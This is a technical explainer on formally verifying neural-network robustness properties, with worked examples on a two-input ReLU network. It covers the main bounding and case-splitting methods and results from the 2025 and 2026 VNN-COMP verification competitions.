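Verifiers work best with linear inequalities, but softmax contains exponentials. Afzal and colleagues therefore replace each condition on confidence with a condition on the gap g between the top score and the runner-up. For a given gap, confidence is at most 1/(1 + e^(−g)), and it approaches this limit when the classes below the top two contribute almost nothing. Setting the limit to 80% gives e^(−g) = 1/4, so g = ln 4, or about 1.39. If the gap is smaller than ln 4, the confidence is below 80%.

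The reverse does not hold, because with ten classes the nine losing classes may all tie, and a lead of ln 4 (about 1.39) then gives a confidence of 1/(1 + 9/4), or about 31%. For example, a score of 2 for one class and 0 for the other nine gives a confidence of 45%. Relaxed robustness would excuse an error at that confidence, but the substitute counts it as a violation because the lead of 2 is greater than 1.39. A "proved" verdict remains sound, but a reported counterexample may have a confidence as low as 31%. With two classes the substitute is exact, and with 1,000 classes that minimum falls to 0.4%.

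Strong robustness needs the opposite kind of bound: the lead must be large enough to guarantee that confidence stays above τ₂. For τ₂ = 30% and ten classes, the required lead is ln(9 × 0.3/0.7), or about 1.35, which is enough even if all nine losing classes tie. If only one losing class is close, an output with a confidence of up to 79% can fail because its lead is too small.

These conditions are all combinations, with "and" and "or", of linear inequalities over the scores and comparisons of a confidence with a constant, and any such combination can serve as a postcondition. After the substitution only linear inequalities are left, but most verifiers are tuned for simpler combinations of them. Afzal and colleagues therefore add a few layers to the end of the network, which compute the postcondition and output a single number to compare with a constant. For instance, two expressions are both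 at most zero exactly when the sum of their ReLUs is zero. Mixtures of "and" and "or" take more steps and introduce a small tolerance, set to 0.0001 in the experiments. A proof for the extended network always holds for the original one, but a counterexample may fall short of a real violation by up to twice the tolerance, though none did in the experiments.

### What the 8,870 benchmarks found

The experiments covered 8,870 benchmarks, on networks with up to 138 million parameters. This number apparently counts every combination of property and threshold, since there are only 458 underlying cases, each a network with one robustness query. On MNIST, the extra layers allowed Afzal and colleagues to use α,β-CROWN, which timed out less often than Marabou, an older constraint-based verifier. Marabou also did better with the extra layers than with the same properties written directly as constraints.

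For the 305 CIFAR-10 cases, with k and K both set to 2, the verdicts were:

| Postcondition | Proved | Refuted | Timed out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same label | 72.1% | 14.4% | 13.4% |
| Top-2 | 45.2% | 13.5% | 41.3% |
| Top-2, weaker version | 51.5% | 9.2% | 39.3% |
| Affinity | 53.1% | 9.5% | 37.4% |

A more forgiving postcondition can lead to fewer certificates in practice. The verifier proved the same-label condition in 220 cases but the weaker top-2 condition in only 157. Because the same-label condition implies the top-2 condition, the latter must be true in at least those 220 cases, so at least 63 of the verifier's 120 timeouts on it concern true properties. Afzal and colleagues suspect that the top-2 condition's more complicated logical form caused the drop.

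The results for relaxed robustness depended heavily on how confident each network normally is. Of 45 German traffic sign cases, the verifier refuted relaxed robustness in 42 and timed out on 3 at every threshold up to 98%. These networks were 100% confident on every unaltered image and nearly as confident in their errors. A change of 5/255 caused an 80 km/h sign to be classified as a 120 km/h sign with 99.99% confidence, which is too high for any reasonable threshold to permit the error.

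The MNIST networks, by contrast, had low confidence even when they were right. In two printed examples, the network classifies the original image correctly with about 23% confidence and the altered image incorrectly with about 21%. Under a threshold of 80%, both errors count as uncertain and are allowed, although the network was hardly more confident when it was right. Low confidence also affected the test of strong robustness. The threshold τ₁ was 57.5%, the average confidence over all the unaltered images, but no MNIST image reached it, so every MNIST case passed trivially. When Afzal and colleagues reran MNIST with τ₁ = 22%, only trivial cases passed once τ₂ rose above 15%. A confidence threshold has to be set for each network, and a result is hard to interpret if it omits the network's usual confidence.

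### Abstention and output regions

A classifier can also have an extra output, written ⊥, that means "no answer". The postcondition then accepts an abstention:

**for every x' in B(x), class(f(x')) is c or ⊥**

If some altered image makes the classifier abstain, the same-label guarantee is false, because ⊥ is a different output from c, but the guarantee that allows either c or ⊥ may still be true. A classifier that always abstains meets this condition but is useless, so the certified share should be reported with the abstention rate. The condition also doesn't prevent an attacker from forcing abstentions, which is harmless if a person takes over but lets the attacker shut the system down if nobody does.

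All the postconditions so far compare y' with a base output or a true label. Some properties need neither. ACAS Xu is a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft, and researchers often verify a set of neural networks made for it. The inputs describe the position, heading and speed of another aircraft, and the output is one of five pieces of advice: a weak or strong turn to the left or right, or "clear of conflict". One property covers a region R of situations in which the other aircraft is directly ahead and approaching:

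**for every x' in R, class(f(x')) is not "clear of conflict"**

A network that advises a left turn in one part of R and a right turn in another satisfies this property but fails a same-label condition over R. The reverse is true of a network that outputs "clear of conflict" throughout R. Vehicle notes that ACAS Xu properties and robustness have the same overall shape, a constraint on the inputs followed by a constraint on the outputs. The difference is that an engineer can write the ACAS Xu constraint from knowledge of flying, because the five inputs are physical quantities rather than pixel values.

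### Global robustness compares two runs

A counterexample to global robustness is a pair of inputs. A pair is needed because global robustness has no fixed base input, so the verifier has nothing to compare a single output with (Boetius and Leue, 2023, *Verifying Global Neural Network Specifications using Hyperproperties*).

The literal requirement fails at every decision boundary, so only a constant classifier can meet it. With a radius of 8/255, any image can be turned into any other in at most 32 moves, each shifting every pixel value up to 8 steps towards its target, since 32 × 8 is more than 255. If no single move may change the class, all images must have the same class. The argument works for stored images with whole-number pixel values as well as for continuous ones.

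One way out is to limit the change in the scores and say nothing about the class. *Branch and Bound for Relational Verification of Neural Networks* uses this form for a single output ℓ:

**for all x1 and x2 in the input space, if ‖x1 − x2‖∞ ≤ ε, then |f_ℓ(x1) − f_ℓ(x2)| ≤ δ**

A postcondition that limits how much the output can change suits controllers, whose outputs are quantities rather than classes. For example, an adaptive cruise control should not change its action drastically when the situation on the road barely changes. For a classifier, this postcondition is weaker than requiring the class to stay the same, since a small change in the scores can still flip the class.

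The small network meets this condition for both of its scores with ε = 0.2 and δ = 0.3. If both inputs change by at most 0.2, then x1 + 0.5·x2 changes by at most 0.3, and ReLU never enlarges a difference. Yet the class still changes between (2, −1.5) and (2, −1.7). Analysing both runs together also gives a tighter bound than analysing them separately. If the inputs lie between −2 and 2, y1 can be anything from 0.8 to 3.8, so separate analyses would show only that the two values of y1 differ by at most 3, which is ten times the true limit.

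The other way out is to let the classifier abstain near a boundary, which Boetius and Leue write as a choice of three:

**class(f(x1)) = ⊥, or class(f(x2)) = ⊥, or class(f(x1)) = class(f(x2))**

The chain of 32 moves can now go from one class to another through abstentions. Boetius and Leue add that this version may suit some applications better because it allows a lack of robustness on images of pure noise.

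A postcondition can treat low confidence as a form of abstention. *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs* compares two such conditions. The asymmetric condition requires that no small change to an input alter a high-confidence classification, however low the new confidence is. The symmetric condition requires two nearby inputs to get the same class only if the network is highly confident about both. Suppose the confidence threshold is 80%, and an image is classified as "dog" at 90% and its neighbour as "cat" at 51%. This pair violates the asymmetric condition but satisfies the symmetric one. The paper reports that the asymmetric condition can fail even for networks that seem secure, and argues for the symmetric one where people check low-confidence predictions by hand. If nobody checks them, the 51% "cat" is treated as an ordinary answer. A network whose confidence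 never reaches the threshold satisfies both conditions trivially.

In experiments, the paper's tool handled networks with a layer of 500 ReLUs or six layers of 50, and with up to 561 inputs. The earlier verifier for this kind of property handled up to 15 ReLUs. Even the largest network tested had fewer inputs than a CIFAR-10 image would require.

### Writing a two-run query

Version 1.0 of the VNN-LIB file format allowed one network with one input and one output, so it had no direct way to refer to two runs. According to *VNN-LIB 2.0*, people worked around this by merging two copies of the network into a single file. The verifier then could not reuse results about one copy for the other, and the file it checked was not the file that would run.

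Version 2.0 lets a query declare several networks and mark one as "equal to" another, which means that both names refer to the same model file. For the small network, the score-change property above becomes a query with these parts:

1. The version number of the format.
2. A network f with an input X of two numbers and an output Y of two numbers.
3. A second network, marked as equal to f, with its own input U and output V.
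4. An assertion that all the numbers in X and U lie between −2 and 2.
5. An assertion that X and U differ by at most 0.2 in each position.
6. An assertion that Y and V differ by more than 0.3 in at least one position.

Part 6 negates the postcondition, so a solver proves the property by finding the query unsatisfiable, as it should here. If part 6 instead requires the first score to be higher in Y and the second to be higher in V, the query is satisfiable, and the solver can return (2, −1.5) and (2, −1.7). Each declaration also gives a number type, which affects whether the proof covers the arithmetic of the running program.

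A second marker, "isomorphic to", marks two networks with the same structure but different weights. An engineer can use it to ask whether a network still gives nearly the same outputs after retraining or after compression to less precise numbers.

### Is the base image's label the right standard?

Both the same-label and the correct-label postconditions assume that one label is right for the whole perturbation set. An untidy handwritten digit may look like both a 0 and a 6. If a tiny perturbation changes the network's answer from 0 to 6, the verifier reports a counterexample, but a person may find both answers reasonable.

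In *False Positives in Robustness Checking of Neural Networks*, Afzal, Gupta and colleagues measured how often a counterexample is a false positive, meaning that the network's answer is among the labels a domain expert would accept for the altered image. They used a panel of other classifiers in place of the expert, 9 for MNIST and 13 for CIFAR-10, and accepted a label if about 30% of the panel chose it. They checked the panel's decisions by hand for one network per dataset, at a radius of 0.03.

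For the MNIST network, α,β-CROWN had found counterexamples for 695 images, and the panel classed 48 of them as false positives. The researchers overturned 13 of those by hand and added 44 that the panel had missed, for a total of 79, or 11.4% (the paper reports 12.86%, which does not match its own counts). For CIFAR-10, the corrected figure was 35 out of 615, or 5.7%. These rates are rough because the paper does not say who judged the images or how often judges disagreed.

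A change of 0.03 per pixel is too small to change which digit an image shows, unlike the changes of 0.4 that Tramèr and colleagues studied. The ambiguity must mostly have been in the original images, so shrinking the perturbation set would not remove it. The proposed remedy is to change the postcondition. The panel first lists the acceptable labels E(x) for the unaltered image, and the network may then give any of them.

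**for every x' in B(x), class(f(x')) is in E(x)**

With this condition, the share of false positives for the MNIST network fell to 22 out of 682, or 3.2%. Afzal and colleagues conclude that the usual robustness property can be too strict. But their counts suggest that the effect on certificates is small, since the number of images the verifier could certify rose only from 294 to 307, out of 993. For most of the ambiguous images, the verifier found another counterexample whose label nobody would accept. So the base image's label seems a tolerable standard for these datasets, and nearly nine in ten of the reported counterexamples on MNIST were real errors.

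In *Towards Reliable Neural Specifications*, Geng, Le and colleagues (2023) raise the more basic objection that balls around labelled images cover almost none of the inputs that matter. They show an MNIST test image of a 1 whose nearest training image is 0.53 away in the ℓ∞ norm. An adversarial example lies only 0.2 from that training image, so any ball around the training image for which the guarantee holds must have a radius below 0.2, which is too small to reach the test image. Balls around the training images covered 0% of the test images.

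They propose to specify by the network's internal activity. A ReLU unit is on if its input is positive and off otherwise. For each class, they record which units are on, or off, for at least a chosen share of the training images. These units and their states form the neuron activation pattern of the class, and the guarantee becomes:

**for every x' that matches the pattern of class c, class(f(x')) = c**

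This replaces the perturbation set as well as the label, since the region is now all inputs that match the pattern, however far they are from any training image. An ordinary verifier can check the statement because fixing a unit as on or off makes its ReLU linear. It can also check that no input matches the patterns of two classes. Geng and colleagues report that verified patterns covered up to 84% of the MNIST test images. On CIFAR-10, adding the pattern as an extra condition to an ordinary ball allowed radii up to ten times as large.

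Lowering the share of a class's training images on which a unit must agree means that fewer images of other classes match the pattern, but also fewer images of the class itself. When a unit had to agree on all the training images, 967 of the 980 test images of a 0 matched the pattern for 0, as did 20 images of other digits. At 99%, these numbers fell to 775 and 1, and at 90% to 111 and 0.

The proof establishes that the network outputs "0" for every input that matches the pattern. As those 20 images show, it can't establish that every such input is a 0, because the pattern comes from the same network that is being verified. Geng and colleagues print a test image labeled 7 in the dataset that matches their verified pattern for 1, and present it as a sign that the data are imperfect. It could equally be a mistake that the network and its pattern share, and only a person looking at the digit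 can decide which it is. The guarantee also doesn't cover images that match no pattern, and an attacker is free to submit one.

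## Proving by bounds and case analysis

A verifier can prove that the chosen class wins everywhere in a perturbation set by finding a positive lower bound on the margin over that set, without computing the margin at every point. *Clip-and-Verify*, by Zhou, Chavez and colleagues, describes existing verifiers in these terms. The methods differ in how close their lower bound is to the true minimum and in how much computation they need.

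The two-input network from the first section is small enough to try each method by hand. Its margin is

**m = 0.8 + h1 − h2, where h1 = ReLU(x1 + 0.5·x2) and h2 = ReLU(x1)**

Both inputs lie between −ε and ε, and we want to know how large ε can be while m stays positive.

### Lipschitz constants

A Lipschitz constant for the margin is a number L such that moving the input by a distance d never changes the margin by more than L·d. The margin at (0, 0) is 0.8, so it stays positive at every point within ε if

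**0.8 > L·ε**

The usual way to find L is to bound each layer separately and multiply the bounds. If both inputs change by at most ε, then x1 + 0.5·x2 changes by at most 1.5ε and x1 by at most ε. The first layer's norm is the larger factor, 1.5. ReLU never enlarges a difference, so its factor is 1. The last layer subtracts h2 from h1, which can at most double a change, so its factor is 2. The product is 3, and the check succeeds for every radius below 0.8/3, or about 0.27.

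This constant is too large because the product allows h1 and h2 to change by 1.5ε each, in opposite directions. But h2 changes by at most ε, and h1 and h2 both rise with x1. The smallest constant valid for the whole input space is 1.5, and even this would certify a radius of only 0.53. The margin changes at that rate only where h1 is positive and h2 is zero, and the margin there is above 0.8, so the prediction is still class 1. A Lipschitz constant limits increases in the margin as well as decreases, although only a decrease can break the guarantee.

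*Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (Murray, 2026) describes the version for ℓ2 distance, which uses a separate constant for each competing class and derives these constants from the layers' spectral norms. The spectral norm of a weight matrix is the largest factor by which the matrix can increase a vector's ℓ2 length. Software has to approximate it iteratively, and a sound certifier needs an upper bound, because with a constant that is too small it could certify an input that has a counterexample.

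In the first layer of the small network, an input change in the direction (1, 0) grows by a factor of √2, about 1.414, but other directions grow more, so this number is too low to be an upper bound. The square root of the sum of the squared weights, here 1.5, is never too low. Gram iteration tightens this bound by multiplying the matrix by its own transpose, applying the same formula to the result, and taking another square root. One step gives 1.4615, and more steps approach the true value, 1.4604, from above. The last layer's factor is √2, so L is about 2.07 and the certified ℓ2 radius is about 0.39, while the nearest counterexample is 1.79 away.

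This method's strength is its speed. The constants depend only on the weights, so a certifier computes them once, and each new input then needs one run of the network and a few comparisons. Murray reports times of milliseconds per input, certifies all 500,000 test cases in the HIGGS dataset, and notes that recent work has applied the method to models with billions of parameters.

### Interval propagation

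Interval propagation carries a lowest and a highest possible value for every number in the network, one layer at a time. For a weighted sum, the lowest value combines the low ends of the inputs with positive weights and the high ends of those with negative weights. ReLU applies to each end separately. For the small network this gives:

1. x1 and x2 lie between −ε and ε.
2. x1 + 0.5·x2 lies between −1.5ε and 1.5ε.
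3. h1 lies between 0 and 1.5ε, and h2 lies between 0 and ε.
4. m is at least 0.8 + 0 − ε.

The guarantee therefore holds for every ε below 0.8, about three times the radius obtained from the layer norms. The computation still takes only about twice the arithmetic of an ordinary run.

The bound in step 4 combines h1 = 0 with h2 = ε, which no input can produce. If h2 = ε, then x1 = ε, so x1 + 0.5·x2 is at least 0.5ε, and so is h1. Intervals allow the impossible combination because they store each value's range but not how the values depend on each other. In a deep network, the analysis bounds each layer using the worst combination of ranges that were already too wide, and the ranges can quickly become useless.

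### Linear relaxation

Linear relaxation keeps part of the dependence by bounding each ReLU with straight lines, so every bound is still a formula in x1 and x2. We need an upper bound on h2 and a lower bound on h1 to prove that m is large.

For h2, the graph of ReLU between −ε and ε lies below the line that joins its two ends. At x1 = −ε the value is 0 and at x1 = ε it is ε, so

**h2 ≤ 0.5·x1 + 0.5·ε**

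For h1, any line through the origin with a slope a between 0 and 1 lies on or below the graph:

**h1 ≥ a·(x1 + 0.5·x2)**

Substituting both into the margin gives

**m ≥ 0.8 − 0.5·ε + (a − 0.5)·x1 + 0.5·a·x2**

The right-hand side is linear, so its minimum over the square is easy to find, because each input simply takes whichever end of its range makes the expression smaller. The result depends on the slope:

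- With a = 0, m ≥ 0.8 − ε, the same as interval propagation.
- With a = 1, m ≥ 0.8 − 1.5·ε, which is worse.
- With a = 0.5, the x1 terms cancel and m ≥ 0.8 − 0.75·ε.

The best slope, 0.5, proves the guarantee for every ε below about 1.07. At ε = 1 it gives a lower bound of 0.05 on the margin, while slopes 0 and 1 give bounds of −0.2 and −0.7, which are too low to prove the guarantee. All three bounds are sound, so a verifier can try different slopes and keep the highest bound.

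α,β-CROWN, which Kaulen and colleagues list as the winner of the 2025 competition, works on this principle. Its bounding method, CROWN, passes linear bounds through the network, and α-CROWN adjusts the slopes by gradient ascent, a series of small changes that each raise the final lower bound. This is ordinary optimisation of the kind that trains networks, and it runs well on graphics processors.

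Other tools carry shapes through the network. CORA and PyRAT use zonotopes, in which every value is a linear formula in a shared list of unknowns that each range from −1 to 1. Each ReLU that could be either on or off adds a new unknown to cover its approximation error. For the small network, the standard zonotope approximation encloses each ReLU between two parallel lines of slope 0.5 and also gives 0.8 − 0.75·ε. nnenum and NNV use star sets, which add linear constraints on the unknowns. Star sets can represent the network's outputs exactly if the tool splits the set whenever a ReLU could be either on or off.

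### Splitting on the sign of x1

The remaining error comes from the bend in ReLU. On each side of zero the function is a straight line and needs no approximation, so we can split the square in two and prove the guarantee on each part.

If x1 ≤ 0, then h2 = 0. The margin is 0.8 + h1, which is at least 0.8.

If x1 ≥ 0, then h2 = x1. With the slope a = 1, h1 is at least x1 + 0.5·x2, so

**m ≥ 0.8 + x1 + 0.5·x2 − x1 = 0.8 + 0.5·x2 ≥ 0.8 − 0.5·ε**

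The two parts cover the whole square, so the margin is at least 0.8 − 0.5·ε everywhere, and the guarantee holds for every ε below 1.6. The slope a = 1, which gave the worst bound before the split, gives the best one here, so verifiers adjust the slopes again for every part.

No better bound is possible, because the margin at the point (ε, −ε) is exactly 0.8 − 0.5·ε. At ε = 1.6, classes 1 and 2 tie, which already breaks the postcondition. At ε = 1.7, the point (1.7, −1.7) gives h1 = 0.85 and h2 = 1.7, so the margin is −0.05 and class 2 wins. The case analysis also shows that class 1 fails to win exactly when x1 ≥ 0.8 and x2 ≤ −1.6.

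The choice of split matters. Splitting on the sign of x1 + 0.5·x2 makes h1 exact, but if we keep the old line for h2, both parts still give 0.8 − 0.75·ε, so the split doubles the work without improving the bound. The split helps only if we also update the range of x1. Where x1 + 0.5·x2 ≥ 0, x1 can't be below −0.5·ε, and a new line for h2 over this shorter range raises the bound to about 0.8 − 0.67·ε. Where x1 + 0.5·x2 ≤ 0, x1 can't exceed 0.5·ε, and the bound becomes 0.8 − 0.5·ε. Together, these bounds prove robustness at every radius below 1.2. Clip-and-Verify uses the conditions from earlier splits in this way to discard parts of the input region and tighten the ranges inside the network. Its developers told Kaulen and colleagues that it more than halved the problem size and total running time on one class of control problems.

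Sometimes an extra inequality makes a split unnecessary. The inputs to the two ReLUs differ by 0.5·x2, which is at most 0.5·ε in absolute value, and ReLU never enlarges a difference, so h2 ≤ h1 + 0.5·ε. Substituting this into the margin gives 0.8 − 0.5·ε in one step. An inequality that every real input satisfies but some points of the relaxation violate is called a cutting plane. α,β-CROWN also uses cutting planes, although useful ones are much harder to find in a large network.

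### When "unknown" describes the method

For one and the same network, the verdict depends on the method:

| Method | Lower bound on m | ε = 0.5 | ε = 1 | ε = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer norms | 0.8 − 3ε | unknown | unknown | unknown |
| Intervals | 0.8 − ε | proved | unknown | unknown |
| Linear bounds, a = 0.5 | 0.8 − 0.75ε | proved | proved | unknown |
| Split on the sign of x1 | 0.8 − 0.5ε | proved | proved | proved |

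The guarantee holds at all three radii, so every "unknown" in this table comes from a loose bound. A negative lower bound also does not show where the network is weak. At ε = 1.2, linear relaxation gives a minimum margin of −0.1, at x1 = 0.6 and x2 = −1.2, but the real margin there is 0.2. The relaxation allows h2 to be 0.9 at that point, where the network computes 0.6.

The same thing happens with trained networks. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* includes a deliberately minimal tool called SuperSimple, which runs a projected gradient descent attack, then tries linear bounds, and never splits into cases. The safeNLP problems concern small networks that classify sentences after another model has turned each sentence into a list of 30 numbers. SuperSimple refuted 662 of the 1,080 safeNLP instances, proved 161, and left 257 undecided. α,β-CROWN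 and a newer tool, Vibecheck, both split into cases. Each refuted 662 instances and proved the other 418, so by their verdicts all 257 guarantees that SuperSimple left undecided were true.

A low certified accuracy can therefore mean either that the network is fragile or that the verifier is weak, and counting the counterexamples helps to tell which.

### Branch and bound

A verifier can automate the reasoning above for a network with thousands of ReLUs. The general procedure is called branch and bound:

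1. Search for a counterexample with an attack. If the attack finds one, return "refuted".
2. Compute a lower bound on the margin over the whole perturbation set. If it is positive, return "proved".
3. Otherwise, split the problem into two parts that together cover it.
4. Compute a bound for each part, and discard the parts where it is positive.
5. Keep splitting the parts that remain. If none remain, return "proved". If time runs out, return "unknown".

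Branch and bound can split either the input region or the state of a ReLU. Splitting the inputs works with any kind of network but may require many pieces. For the small network, suppose we use only intervals and cut the range of x1 from 0 to ε into k equal pieces. The bound is then 0.8 − (0.5 + 1/k)·ε. With ten pieces we can prove robustness for radii below 1.33, and with a hundred for radii below about 1.57, but no finite number reaches 1.6. With 3,072 input values, halving every range once would produce 2^3072 boxes, or about 10^925. PyRAT therefore splits inputs on small problems and ReLUs on larger networks.

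Splitting on a ReLU removes its approximation error, and a network with n hidden ReLUs has at most 2^n on/off combinations. Once all the states are fixed, the network is linear on the part of the input set that produces those states, and a linear program (a standard method for minimising a linear expression under linear constraints) can find its minimum there exactly. This makes the method complete, but the number of combinations can be enormous. The ACAS Xu collision-avoidance networks have 300 hidden ReLUs each, which allows up to 2^300 combinations, or about 2 × 10^90.

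In practice most ReLUs need no split, because their inputs never change sign over a small perturbation set. Such ReLUs are called stable. If the small network's base input were (3, 0) with ε = 1, then x1 would lie between 2 and 4, and x1 + 0.5·x2 between 1.5 and 4.5. Both ReLUs would always be on, the margin would be 0.8 + 0.5·x2, and linear bounds would give the exact minimum, 0.3, without any split. The difficulty of a problem depends mainly on how many ReLUs are unstable and how strongly they affect the margin.

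Relusplitter, a tool that Li and Nguyen built to make test problems harder, exploits this. It rewrites a network so that every input still gives the same output but more of the ReLUs are unstable. For example, if z always lies between 1 and 3, then ReLU(z) equals z, but so does 2 + ReLU(z − 2) − ReLU(2 − z), which contains two ReLUs that can switch. The network's robustness is unchanged, but the verifier has more cases to check. In the 2026 competition, α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck still solved all 120 instances of the Relusplitter benchmark, while SuperSimple solved 52.

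A split also adds a condition, such as x1 + 0.5·x2 ≥ 0, that the bound should use. Solving a full linear program for each part would be slow, so α,β-CROWN builds the condition into its bound propagation. In the part of the small network where the condition holds, the linear bound is

**m ≥ 0.8 − 0.5·ε + 0.5·x1 + 0.5·x2**

Over the whole square, the right-hand side can fall to 0.8 − 1.5·ε. In this part, x1 + 0.5·x2 is never negative, so we can subtract β·(x1 + 0.5·x2) for any β ≥ 0 and still have a valid lower bound. With β = 0.5, the x1 terms cancel and the bound rises to 0.8 − 0.75·ε, the value a linear program would find. The verifier adjusts multipliers like β together with the slopes, and a graphics processor can handle many parts at once.

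### Mixed-integer programming and SMT solving

A mixed-integer program is an optimisation problem with linear constraints in which some variables must be whole numbers. Such a program can represent a ReLU exactly with one variable d that is either 0 or 1. For h2 in the small network, the constraints are:

- h2 ≥ 0 and h2 ≥ x1
- h2 ≤ ε·d
- h2 ≤ x1 + ε·(1 − d)

If d = 1, these constraints force h2 = x1. If d = 0, they force h2 = 0 and allow only inputs with x1 ≤ 0. With similar constraints for h1, a general-purpose solver can find the exact smallest margin m over the square.

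The solver begins by allowing d to be any number from 0 to 1. Adding the last two constraints gives 2·h2 ≤ x1 + ε, which is the line from linear relaxation, so the solver's starting bound is again 0.8 − 0.75·ε. At ε = 1.5 this is −0.325, which is too low to prove the property. The solver then tries d = 0, where m is at least 0.8, and d = 1, where m is at least 0.05. Setting d to 0 or 1 is the same as splitting on the sign of x1, so a mixed-integer solver also does branch and bound.

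The ε in these constraints is a known limit on the size of x1. A looser limit would still be correct, but replacing ε with 100 would let h2 reach about 50 in the starting relaxation, making the starting bound useless. Deep inside a network, nobody knows the exact ranges, and the solver's speed depends on how tight the limits are. α,β-CROWN uses mixed-integer programming only for smaller networks and takes the limits from its own linear bounds.

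SMT stands for satisfiability modulo theories. An SMT solver takes a formula that combines "and", "or" and "not" with statements from a theory such as linear arithmetic, and searches for values that make it true. Verification fits this form well, and Cordeiro and colleagues note that the original VNN-LIB format was a subset of SMT-LIB, the standard input language for such solvers. The solver receives the negated guarantee and tries to satisfy it. For the small network with ε = 1, it looks for a point where m ≤ 0:

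1. It tries x1 < 0. Then h2 = 0 and m is at least 0.8, which contradicts m ≤ 0. The solver records that x1 < 0 is impossible.
2. It tries x1 ≥ 0 with x1 + 0.5·x2 ≥ 0. Then m = 0.8 + 0.5·x2, so m ≤ 0 requires x2 ≤ −1.6, but x2 is at least −1.
3. It tries x1 ≥ 0 with x1 + 0.5·x2 < 0. Then m = 0.8 − x1, so x1 must be at least 0.8. But then x2 would have to be below −1.6, which is again impossible.

No option is left, so the formula is unsatisfiable, which proves the guarantee. With ε = 2, the solver would succeed at the second step and could return (2, −2).

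The record from the first step eliminated two of the four on/off combinations, because the contradiction did not depend on h1. Recording contradictions in this way is called conflict-driven clause learning, and SMT solvers add it to plain case analysis. If three ReLU states among thousands cause a contradiction, the solver never has to try those three together again, whatever the other states are. NeuralSAT combines clause learning with fast approximate bounds for detecting contradictions, and came second in the 2025 competition. Its developers say that it needs no tuning for individual problems.

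### Why no method is fast on every network

In 2017, Katz and colleagues introduced the SMT-based verifier Reluplex, along with small arrangements of ReLUs that imitate logical operations. Verification is NP-complete because these arrangements can turn any instance of 3-SAT, a hard logic problem, into a question about a neural network. A verifier that was fast on every ReLU network would therefore also be fast on 3-SAT.

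The 3-SAT problem is to decide whether some choice of true and false for the variables satisfies every clause in a list, where each clause has three terms, such as "A or B or not C". Nobody knows a method that is fast on every list, and most computer scientists believe none exists.

To build the network, represent each variable by an input between 0 and 1, where 0 means false and 1 means true. The clause "A or B or not C" fails only when A and B are 0 and C is 1. One ReLU detects this:

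**r = ReLU(C − A − B)**

If the inputs are 0 or 1, then r is 1 when the clause fails and 0 otherwise. Let the first output y1 be 1 minus the sum of r over all clauses, so that y1 ≥ 1 exactly when every clause holds.

An input such as 0.5 is neither true nor false, so the network also needs a way to rule it out. For each input x, compute

**s = ReLU(x) − ReLU(2x − 1)**

This is 0 when x is 0 or 1 and positive anywhere in between. Let the second output y2 be the sum of these values. Some input then gives y1 ≥ 1 and y2 ≤ 0 exactly when the clauses have a solution. The network has a single hidden layer with one ReLU per clause and two per variable, so it is hardly larger than the logic problem.

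This shows that deciding whether a counterexample exists is at least as hard as 3-SAT. The problem is also in NP, because a linear program can quickly confirm that a counterexample exists when given the on/off state of every ReLU. It is therefore NP-complete. Nobody knows a comparably short piece of evidence for every case in which no counterexample exists, and some proofs may have to list a huge number of cases.

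NP-completeness is a worst-case result and gives little information about how hard a typical network is to verify. The competition's SAT ReLU benchmark contains 100 networks of this kind, built from random formulas with up to 100 variables. Half of the formulas have a solution. In 2026, α,β-CROWN, Vibecheck, NeuralSAT and a tool called Bright solved all 100.

### What the competitions measured

VNN-COMP, the yearly verification competition, is the best public evidence on how these methods perform. Kaulen and colleagues report that the 2025 edition had 16 regular benchmarks, which at least half of the participating teams had voted to include, and 9 extended ones. All tools ran on rented computers of equal cost. The time limits within a benchmark could total at most six hours, so most instances had limits of seconds or minutes.

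The organisers rank the tools by their total score across the benchmarks. On each benchmark, they rescale the points for right and wrong answers so that the best tool gets 100. In 2026, for example, α,β-CROWN earned 1,600 points on CIFAR-100, a dataset of small images in 100 classes, and NeuralSAT earned 1,370, so their scores were 100 and 85.6. Since 2025, tools have earned no bonus for faster answers.

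α,β-CROWN won in 2025 with 1,566.9 out of a possible 1,600, ahead of NeuralSAT with 1,430.2 and PyRAT with 1,228.4. On the regular benchmarks it solved 2,575 instances, with 1,493 proofs and 1,082 counterexamples. Kaulen and colleagues observe that the best tools seem to be converging on linear bounds combined with branch and bound on graphics processors.

The 2026 edition had 24 regular benchmarks with 3,373 instances. The leading tools compare with SuperSimple as follows:

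| Tool | Proofs | Counterexamples | Solved | Share of instances |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 1,982 | 1,182 | 3,164 | 93.8% |
| Vibecheck | 1,947 | 1,161 | 3,108 | 92.1% |
| PyRAT | 1,586 | 1,093 | 2,679 | 79.4% |
| NeuralSAT | 1,639 | 998 | 2,637 | 78.2% |
| SuperSimple | 544 | 1,007 | 1,551 | 46.0% |

SuperSimple's attack found nearly as many counterexamples as the leading tools, but its bounds produced only about a quarter as many proofs as α,β-CROWN. Most of the counterexamples in these benchmarks are easy to find, and most of the proofs need splitting. The gap is partly because the people who proposed the CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet benchmarks removed the images that plain linear bounds could certify.

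Vibecheck's second place is surprising because Wehbe and Bak built it in two months with an AI coding assistant, Claude Code, from known techniques and a possibly new branch-and-bound solver. The field's ideas now seem to be understood well enough for a newcomer to catch up quickly, although some of that speed must come from the public benchmarks, on which anyone can test a new tool.

The 93.8% applies only to this set of benchmarks. SafeNLP alone supplies 32% of the instances, and its networks have only 128 hidden ReLUs. Without it, α,β-CROWN's share falls to 90.9%. The benchmarks also change from year to year, so the rise from 2,575 to 3,164 solved instances doesn't measure progress. The 2025 and 2026 reports both suggest adding fixed benchmarks to measure it. ACAS Xu is the closest to a fixed benchmark so far. Its original verification times ranged from seconds to days, and some instances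 never finished. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* reports a time limit of 116 seconds per instance, and PyRAT proved the first 27 in about two seconds or less each. Newer hardware accounts for part of the difference.

### Where each method stops scaling

A network's parameter count is a poor guide to how hard it is to verify. In 2026, α,β-CROWN proved all 18 properties of VGG-16, an image classifier with 138 million parameters. The properties allow changes to as little as one pixel or as much as all 150,528 input values. The LSNC-ReLU benchmark uses a network with only 275 parameters and tests the stability of a controller for a small flying vehicle. Of its 80 properties, α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck proved 68 and refuted 12, but no other tool proved any. A stability guarantee covers a large region in which many ReLUs can switch, while an image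 guarantee usually covers a tiny region around one picture.

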